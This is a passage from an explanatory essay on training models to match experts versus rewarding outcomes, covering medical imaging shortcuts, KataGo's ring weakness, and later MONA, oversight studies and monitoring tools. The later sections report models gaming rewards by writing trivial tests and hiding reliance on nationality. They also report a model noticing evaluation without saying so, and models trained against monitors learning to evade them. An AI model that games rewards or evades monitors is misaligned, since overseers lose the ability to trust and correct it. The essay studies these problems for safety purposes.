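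The best networks have not necessarily discovered better cues than people use. Linsley and colleagues think some of the new strategies could be valuable in medical imaging, but their example pictures show an accurate network relying on watermarks and backgrounds, which look more like shortcuts. Fel and colleagues consider shortcuts as likely an explanation as superhuman skill, partly because ImageNet contains labelling errors. A network can raise its score by learning the dataset's quirks.

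The trend also doesn't prove that departing from human strategies made the networks more accurate. Newer networks differ from older ones in design, size and training data, any of which could affect both accuracy and the maps. The networks haven't become less human-like in every way, either. Linsley and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate networks made mistakes that were more like people's.

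### Raising both at once

Accuracy and human-likeness can also rise together. Fel and colleagues developed a training method called the neural harmonizer, which uses the joint loss in supervised training. In simplified form, its agreement term is

L_agreement = Σᵢ distance(Pᵢ(model's map), Pᵢ(human map))

Pᵢ is the map at a given level of blur. Comparing the maps at several levels penalises the network for errors in both fine detail and rough location. Before comparing the two maps, the method puts them on the same scale and keeps only their above-average parts, so the comparison depends on the regions that matter most to the network or to people. Photographs without a human map affect only L_task.

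With this training, a vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by about 4%. Two older kinds of network also improved on both measures. A fourth network, EfficientNetB0, improved its match with people a lot but gained little accuracy.

The better match is weak evidence on its own, because the harmonizer trains the same kind of map that the researchers used to measure the match. But the harmonized transformer also became more like people in the animal test, which was not part of its training. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change a network's answer. Harmonized networks tolerated larger changes, and the changes that did fool them fell more on the parts people consider important. This suggests that the training affected decisions as well as maps.

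It is less clear that human knowledge produced the gain in accuracy. Fel and colleagues compared the harmonized networks with networks trained only to name objects, but not with networks trained on shuffled human maps. Regularisation could therefore explain part of the gain, as it did in Shrestha and colleagues' study, where random regions worked as well as human ones.

People are very good at recognising bears and shovels, so their maps probably point to valid cues. The experiment shows that a network can learn from people who know what to look for, but it can't show what would happen to a network that had found a valid cue its teachers didn't know about.

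### Three medical cases

Medicine provides better examples, because researchers can train a network to predict something other than an expert's opinion. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, not just the grade a radiologist would give the joint. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Specialists cannot readily tell sex or race from these images.

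| Image | What the network predicted | Data | Result on new people from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-ray | Pain reported by the patient | 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training | Accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for radiologists' grades |
| Photograph of the retina | Sex | 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people for training | 86.5% correct, AUC 0.93 |
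| Chest X-ray | Self-reported race | Three collections of 223,640 to 371,858 films | AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for identifying Black patients |

In all three cases, the network used information that experts had not marked. The cases differ in whether that information was useful, merely present or harmful.

### Pain that the grade does not explain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using visible signs such as a narrowed joint. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. A doctor who trusts the grade might attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, such as stress, and be less likely to offer surgery. The network's result suggests that much of the cause is in the knee and that the standard grade misses it. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, another review, the network also predicted patients' pain 61%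 better than traditional measures.

This is the best candidate of the three for a useful cue that experts had missed. The patients supplied the target, so training could reward the network for detecting something that radiologists had not seen. Radiologists' knowledge still guided the network, which also learned to predict 19 features that they look for, but it was not limited to those features.

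Another possible explanation is that the network recognised patients' race and learned to predict more pain for Black patients. Its scores would then account for part of the racial gap without reflecting anything wrong with the knee. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier study, apparently this one, in which a network that judged arthritis from knee X-rays could not identify race, which counts against this explanation.

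Another result fits both explanations. The network accounted for less of the gap when the researchers trained it on an equally large group without Black patients. They see this as a benefit of diverse training data, and they may well be right. But excluding Black patients also kept the network from learning to use their race as a shortcut.

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained new networks on films from the same project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Their network explained only 14% of the variation in reported pain. Radiologists had given grade 0 to 3,668 of the test films, but patients reported substantial pain in 710 of them. The network correctly flagged 404 of those 710.

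The network also raised many false alarms. At a slightly different pain threshold, it flagged 39% of all knees without that much pain, so the 404 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many grade 0 knees it falsely flagged. The network did worse in the opposite situation, recognising only 13 of the 88 cases with the most severe grade but little pain. Hill and colleagues leave the question of what the network detects to future research. Their study supports the view that the films contain more information about pain than the grade does, but it used the same project's data, so it doesn't show that the cue works elsewhere.

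### Sex in the retina

An earlier network, trained on nearly 1.8 million retinal images, identified sex with an AUC of 0.97. Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues came close, using far fewer images and a tool that required no programming. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 with a more varied group of eye patients.

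Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, taken with a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot responsible for sharp vision, and 69.4% for eyes with foveal disease. Most of the drop seems to come from the disease rather than the new camera or hospital. Korot and colleagues think the network relies partly on the fovea, but eyes with foveal disease may differ in other ways.

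Researchers have since identified part of the cue. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that, in photographs, women's retinas have higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc, and an artery that runs closer to the fovea. A formula based on such measurements identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. The networks do better, so they probably use other differences as well.

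This cue appears to be real, but Korot and colleagues say that identifying sex from the retina has no clinical use in itself. As with the COVID-19 networks, the cue could still become a shortcut if one sex had a disease more often in the training data.

### Race in every part of the film

The networks that Banerjee and colleagues trained to recognise race worked almost as well at other hospitals, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for identifying Black patients. The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. A model given only a patient's body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given only the diseases recorded for the image reached at most 0.61. Reducing the brightness of bone in the images made little difference.

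They couldn't find a location for the cue either. They divided the films into nine squares and trained networks with one square blacked out. Whichever square they removed, the AUC for distinguishing white patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88. Some networks recognised race even in films so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

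An agreement reward would probably not remove such a diffuse cue, just as it would not stop a network from using the sharpness of a whole film.

The cue can do harm only if diagnostic networks use it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one trained to recognise race, and kept the other layers frozen. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They conclude that diagnostic networks are likely to use race in their decisions. But the experiment shows only that the frozen layers carry information about race, because the new layer may use differences that the original one ignored.

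Being able to recover race from a network is poor evidence that the network uses it. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes networks trained to measure breast density from mammograms. After further training, they could recognise race with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not their original training data had included women of different races. Networks originally trained on women of only one race couldn't have learned to use race as a shortcut from that data.

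The potential harm is still serious. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a network used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists could not detect this from the films. Checking whether the network looked at the lungs would not help, since the lungs contain the cue too.

### Strong programs with strange weaknesses

A cue or strategy can also work well in ordinary use and still have a serious hidden weakness. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, like AlphaGo Zero, and is much stronger than any human. Researchers trained another program to beat it. Amateurs could defeat the attacking program, but it regularly beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to prevent its capture. A strong amateur later learned the trick and used it to beat top programs without a computer's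 help during the games.

KataGo's results against normal opponents did not reveal this weakness, because normal games rarely lead to such positions. A medical network may likewise do well on thousands of ordinary films while relying on a cue that fails on an unusual one.

The defeats don't prove that KataGo's unfamiliar moves were bad in the games it normally plays. Rewarding agreement with professionals might not have fixed the problem. A human can easily see that the ring is in danger, but professionals seldom get into such positions, so their games would contain few examples to learn from. Researchers found the weakness by searching for positions where the program fails.

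### A model with three cues

A small mathematical model, invented for illustration, can show what developers gain and lose by penalising every cue that experts have not marked.

Let the outcome have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Three cues predict it, each also with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and none correlated with the others:

- a cue that experts mark, whose correlation with the outcome is h
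- a sound cue that experts do not mark, whose correlation is d
- a shortcut, whose correlation is s in training but −s in deployment, when people use the model

Ordinary training gives each cue a weight equal to its correlation in the training data. Now add a penalty of λ times the squared weights of the two unmarked cues, similar to the one Ross and colleagues used. This multiplies both weights by k = 1/(1 + λ). With no penalty, k is 1. As the penalty grows, k approaches 0, which amounts to a total ban on unmarked cues. The average squared error in deployment is

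1 − h² − (2k − k²)d² + (2k + k²)s²

A model that always guesses the average has an error of 1. The marked cue reduces this by h², and the sound unmarked cue reduces it further. The shortcut increases the error because it now pushes predictions in the wrong direction. The value of k that gives the smallest error is

k = (d² − s²) / (d² + s²)

if d is greater than s, and 0 otherwise. For example, if h = 0.6, d = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the best k is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.67. The table gives the errors for this example and two others, with h = 0.6 throughout. The last column is for developers who know which cue is the shortcut and remove only that one:

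| Unmarked cues | Training error, no penalty | Deployment: no penalty | Deployment: k = 0.6 | Deployment: total ban | Deployment: only the shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4, s = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.568 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| d = 0.4, s = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.755 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| d = 0.2, s = 0.4 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.856 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In the first example, a moderate penalty works better than no penalty or a total ban. The ban is worse than no penalty because it discards a sound cue to get rid of a weaker shortcut. In the other two examples, the shortcut is at least as strong as the sound cue, and the ban is the best of the three options.

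The first and last examples look the same to the developers. In both, the model has a training error of 0.44 and gives one unmarked cue a weight of 0.4 and the other a weight of 0.2. Its agreement with experts is also the same, since experts marked neither cue, so that measure cannot separate d from s. Yet without a penalty, the model is useful in one example and worse than guessing the average in the other.

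As with the COVID-19 films, more data from the training source doesn't help distinguish the useful cue from the shortcut either. Both unmarked cues improve predictions on that data, so developers who use it to tune λ will choose no penalty, and the model will be free to use the shortcut.

A shortcut may stop working instead of reversing, as when a new hospital prints no letters on its films. The best k is then d²/(d² + s²), or 0.8 in the first example. If there is a sound unmarked cue, this value is above zero, so a total ban is not the best choice. A ban makes most sense when developers expect the shortcut to reverse.

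This model is simpler than real cases, where cues are often correlated, experts sometimes mark a shortcut, and a penalty rarely affects two cues equally. A gaze penalty might suppress a valid cue at the edge of the film while leaving a diffuse shortcut untouched. In that case, the penalty could do worse than this model predicts.

Removing only the shortcut gives the lowest error in every row, so identifying the shortcut reduces error more than choosing the best penalty for both cues.

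### Telling the two apart

Testing at new sites can reveal which cues stop working. In the model, the sound cue's correlation stays at d while the shortcut's changes sign. To test the knee network this way, researchers would need X-rays and pain reports from patients outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, preferably from places where race and income relate differently to pain.

Passing this test doesn't make a cue suitable for diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues' networks could recognise patients' race at every hospital where they were tested. Some shortcuts also carry over to other hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues warned. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that use chest drains as a proxy for a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapse they have already diagnosed, so the drain may predict the diagnosis at almost any hospital. A network that relies on it will miss the untreated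 patients who most need a diagnosis.

Researchers can expose this problem with well-chosen later outcomes. For the chest drain, they could test the network only on films taken before treatment and compare its predictions with later diagnoses. For the knee network, they could follow patients with an X-ray grade of 0 but high predicted pain. If the network has found early damage, these patients should develop visible arthritis more often than others with the same grade and reported pain. The Osteoarthritis Initiative followed its participants for ten years, so some of the data may already exist. A treatment trial would be a stronger test, because it could show whether treating the knee relieves the pain.

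For race, researchers would need to compare how often a diagnostic network misses disease in each group, using diagnoses confirmed after the X-ray. A difference would show that the network works less well for one group, but not necessarily that it recognises race, because the X-rays or the disease might differ between the groups in other ways.

Researchers can also alter the cue itself, as in the punctuation test. Removing the chest drain from an X-ray should not change the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. *RoentMod* describes a program that makes realistic changes to chest X-rays for this purpose. Blacking out regions is simpler but less specific. *Mask of Truth* warns that a network can focus on the correct part of a retinal photograph and still use the wrong feature within it.

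Altering a cue shows whether the model uses it, but not whether the cue is sound, because altering either a genuine sign of disease or a printed letter can change the model's answer. To tell the two apart, researchers also need to test the model at new sites or check the cue against later outcomes.

A cue that nobody has identified is also hard to alter. Banerjee and colleagues could make their networks much worse at recognising race only by degrading the films so badly that they would probably be useless for diagnosis. For the knee, researchers might adapt the method Ludwig and Mullainathan used on mug shots. A program could alter an X-ray just enough to raise the predicted pain, and radiologists could compare the two versions. If they noticed a consistent difference, such as a change in bone texture, researchers could measure it directly in new patients and test whether it predicts their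 pain.

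## What follows for supervising models that outperform their supervisors

Following knee patients for years is a sensible way to test one cue, but nobody can do the equivalent for every step a language model takes in writing a program or planning an experiment. Supervisors of such work rely heavily on the model's written account of how it reached its answer. As with X-rays, developers can reward the result, the quality of the reasoning, or how closely the reasoning resembles an expert's.

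Training can improve a model's written reasoning without changing its decision, as it can with attribution maps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model doesn't need the written steps to reach its answer, rewarding better steps may only improve the explanation it gives.

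### A valid step and an expert's step

Suppose a teacher checks how a model adds the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher would add them in order, but the model pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, then multiplies 101 by 50. The model would earn nothing if rewarded for matching the teacher's steps, but full marks if rewarded for valid steps. Even a teacher who hadn't thought of the pairing would approve it on seeing it.

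People can't always recognise a good step in advance, though. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Experts can also favour an approach that cannot work. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, which turned out to be impossible.

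| Step | Would the expert have taken it? | Would the expert approve it in advance? | Did it prove sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to 100 in pairs | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | No | No | Yes |
| Trying to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's others | Yes | Yes | No |

Early research on step-by-step supervision in mathematics rewarded steps for being valid. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using school word problems. Feedback on answers alone led to about as many correct answers, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps in solutions to harder problems as right or wrong. A model trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. The labellers judged whether each step was correct,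 regardless of whether they would have written it themselves.

Rewarding valid steps works well in mathematics because a step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. But whether "The nodule has a smooth edge, so it is probably harmless" is a good step depends on how often smooth nodules turn out to be harmless, and a developer without those figures has to ask a radiologist. Outside mathematics, rewarding valid steps therefore often means rewarding steps that an expert approves. That is still less restrictive than rewarding a model for doing what the expert would have done.

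### Approval before the outcome

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a reinforcement learning method that rewards approved steps regardless of how they turn out. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it for models whose strategies people may not understand well enough to judge.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

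r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action can therefore earn credit for something that happens many steps later, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA replaces the total with

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans whose early steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

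One of the experiments used a programming task with two steps. The model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
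|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easy. With MONA, only the 0.9 counts when the model writes the tests, so the model gains nothing by making them trivial.

Farquhar and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both with MONA and the ordinary way, ten times each, using identical rewards. The models trained the ordinary way learned to write trivial tests. They earned more reward than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

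In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model whose decisions still depended on nationality, which the researchers confirmed by changing only the nationality in the application. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. An outcome reward could not have discouraged the use of nationality here, because using it gave better results.

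The approval has to be independent of the outcome. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the dependence on nationality came back. But the overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. The researchers added random errors to the approval in a simple grid world where an agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon, longer than MONA's single step, at which the agent did the task well without using the exploit.

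MONA has no effect on exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If trivial tests were easier to get right, MONA would favour them too. The model also gains from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. The tasks were small and built to contain an exploit, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would be enough in practice.

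Farquhar and colleagues openly accept that MONA would make some good strategies difficult or impossible to learn, and give Move 37 as an example. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the model might learn. Suppose a share p of the strategies that people can't understand are real discoveries, each worth G, and the rest are exploits, each costing H. Ruling out all of them is better on average when

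(1 − p)H > pG

In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a winning strategy can't be an exploit and there is no reason to forbid strange moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. When a system has access to a company's computers, the harm from an exploit may be enormous. If nine in ten of its strange strategies were discoveries worth 1 unit each and the tenth did 20 units of harm, allowing them all would lose an average of 1.1 units per strategy.

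This is the best case for deliberately accepting a ceiling on the model's performance. It assumes only that people can't tell the discoveries from the exploits in time, so it holds even if experts don't know best. The ceiling is also higher than under imitation, because people can recognise good plans they couldn't have produced. A developer could raise it further by having a research team study each proposal.

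In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. That reason has weakened. By December 2026, Lindsey was listing cyber exploits against real people and systems among the things Claude and other AI systems had done.

### Supervisors who know less than the model

MONA relies on people to judge a model's proposals. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge the answers of a model that knows more than they do. They gave 192 participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. The researchers had chosen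 the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. If they had copied its direct answers, they would have scored 75%.

The published figures account for the four-point loss. The model got 192 questions wrong, one per participant, and participants got 72 of these right. But they also got wrong about 100 of the other 576, which the model had answered correctly. The 72 overstate how well people caught errors, because in 20 of those cases the model itself argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. Careful questioning therefore exposed roughly a fifth of the model's errors.

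As a simple remedy, Recchia and colleagues also had half of the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit, and the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate. Telling people about a possible bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

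In a second experiment, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that part of the advantage probably came from participants knowing things the model didn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

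Deferring to the model can be rational, since someone who is right 55% of the time should usually trust a source that is right 75% of the time. The difficulty is knowing when to stop trusting it. These participants were not specialists, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the results are weak evidence about a radiologist checking a modern system.

The study suggests that gaze maps and dictated reports have the advantage of being independent of the model, whatever their quality as training targets. The REFLACX radiologists read their films without seeing a model's answer, so no model could have influenced where they looked. An expert who approves a model's proposal after reading its arguments is a less independent judge.

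### Teaching people what the machine knows

Supervisors could approve more of a model's strategies if they understood more of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people some of what AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess as well as Go without learning from human games.

They began by looking for concepts in the program's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They represented each concept as a direction v in that space and searched for the simplest one that fitted:

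minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the concept's constraints

Keeping the sum small leaves most of the numbers at zero, so v describes one idea without irrelevant detail. A direction must meet the constraints to count as the concept. The researchers wanted ideas that motivate a plan, so they used the program's search through future moves as well as its network.

Many of the directions might have been useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first kept only the concepts that helped another AI program, which hadn't learned them, choose better moves. Of these, they kept the ones that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They then picked chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

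Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and all did better when tested again. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero developed its own criteria for when each idea applies.

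This study measured a grandmaster's improvement by how often they chose AlphaZero's move, so the measure is again agreement, with the machine now in the expert's place. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's wins show that it is stronger. In medicine, the same procedure could teach doctors a shortcut. If radiologists learned to see whatever the knee network uses, they would agree with it more often whether or not it had found the source of the pain. Before teaching such a concept, researchers would need to confirm that it predicts pain in new patients.

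It is also unclear how much of a model's knowledge people could learn this way. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, and the people they taught were among the best players in the world.

### Choosing between models that give the same answers

Sometimes people can understand the cues a model uses even when they can't judge the model from its answers. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks proposed judging models by their cues when their behaviour is identical, an approach he calls cognition-based oversight. For example, two networks might diagnose every available film identically, one from the lungs and the other from the printed letter.

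Marks and co-authors tested the idea on short biographies. They trained a small language model to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender always predicted profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the model's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

The researchers then tried to correct the model without using any balanced data. They applied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. For example, a feature might activate on female pronouns. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the model's answers and judged that 55 of them were related to gender. Switching those 55 off raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the last layer as well raised it to 93%, as good as a model trained on balanced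 biographies from the start.

Like the penalty Ross and colleagues used, this method requires a person to say what should not matter, but the person rejects a concept, such as gender, rather than a region of the input. That could make it useful against cues spread throughout the input, which a gaze penalty can't target. Signs of gender appear throughout a biography, in names, pronouns and elsewhere, and nobody had to mark each one.

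The person still has to recognise the unwanted feature. Marks expects the method to fail on a harder pair of models, one that judges whether a statement is true and another that judges whether clever people would believe it. The second might contain a feature for "true according to clever people", and telling it from a feature for "true" could be as hard for supervisors as telling the two models' answers apart. The knee network's features would raise the same problem, since nobody has a name for what they detect. Marks therefore suggests starting with cases where the unwanted cue is easy to recognise. For example, if a model is supposed to report whether a vault is secure, its answer should not depend on features that represent the cameras.

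Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in writing, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't reward descriptions for resembling an expert's reasons, so a description may include a cue that no expert would have mentioned. It also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

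Lindsey writes that tools for translating internal activity into text already support the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Reward or audit

Developers can train a model to score well on any of these signals, or leave the signal out of training and use it afterwards to check the model. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a capable model trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Even if the model doesn't learn to evade detection, training it directly on a measure makes that measure less useful as a check, because a good score may come from the training and not from the property the score used to indicate.

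In an invented example, a developer trains 100 networks to read chest X-rays, and half of them rely on a shortcut. The developer compares each network's attribution map with radiologists' gaze. The maps match for 45 of the 50 sound networks and 10 of the 50 that use the shortcut. If the developer keeps only the networks whose maps match, 45 of the remaining 55 are sound, or 82%.

If the developer trains on the gaze instead, the training fixes half of the faulty networks, so 75 of the 100 are sound. But it also makes every map match the gaze, so the maps can no longer help to find the 25 networks that are still faulty.

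| Use of expert gaze | Networks kept | Sound networks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 100 | 50% |
| Audit only | 55 | 82% |
| Training only | 100 | 75% |

In this example, the audit is better for a developer who can discard networks, and the training is better for one who must deploy a single expensive model and cannot train another. If the training fixed 45 of the 50 faulty networks, it would be the better choice for both. If it changed only the maps, as when classifiers learned to satisfy the penalty in their top layer, it would fix none of the networks and make the audit useless.

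An audit also becomes less reliable if developers keep changing a model until it passes, because they are then training on the audit by hand. They can delay this by withholding some experts' records from development and checking how the model responds to altered cues.

Using expert agreement only for audits has another benefit when a model may detect something the experts miss. Rewarding agreement trains away every departure from the experts, whereas an audit gives researchers a chance to investigate it. If a pain network's map highlights part of the knee that radiologists ignore, researchers can test that cue on new patients and keep the network if the cue still predicts pain. These investigations are slow, however, and the network may be using a shortcut in the meantime.

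### Which signal in which situation

The choice of training signal depends largely on whether anyone can check the outcome in time to train on it, and whether experts can recognise good evidence or a good step. The table gives an example of each combination and the signal each position would use.

When outcomes can be checked but experts miss useful cues, supporters of agreement rewards can still penalise attention to the few cues that everyone knows are irrelevant, such as a printed letter. Advance approval looks much more attractive when experts are reliable but outcomes come too late. Supporters of outcome rewards then have to find a measurable substitute for the outcome, which a model may learn to exploit.

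When outcomes can't be checked and experts are unreliable, no position offers a sound training signal for a task as a whole. Rewarding agreement with the experts would teach the model their mistakes, and developers couldn't use outcomes to correct them. Developers could divide the work into steps small enough for people to judge, teach the experts more first, or not let the model act on its own.

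| Situation | Reward only results | Reward agreement | Use experts as a weak guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes checkable, experts reliable: counting objects in a picture | Correct answers | Correct answers and a match with people's cues | People's examples first, then correct answers |
| Outcomes checkable, experts unreliable: finding the source of knee pain | Patients' reports of pain | Patients' reports, with a penalty for cues known to be irrelevant | Experts' cues at first, then patients' reports alone |
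| Outcomes too late, experts reliable: planning a long but familiar engineering project | A measurable substitute, such as passing early tests | Experts' approval of each step in advance | Experts' approval at first, then results as they arrive |
| Outcomes uncheckable, experts unreliable: a research plan that nobody fully understands | None | Approval of any steps small enough to judge | None for the whole plan |
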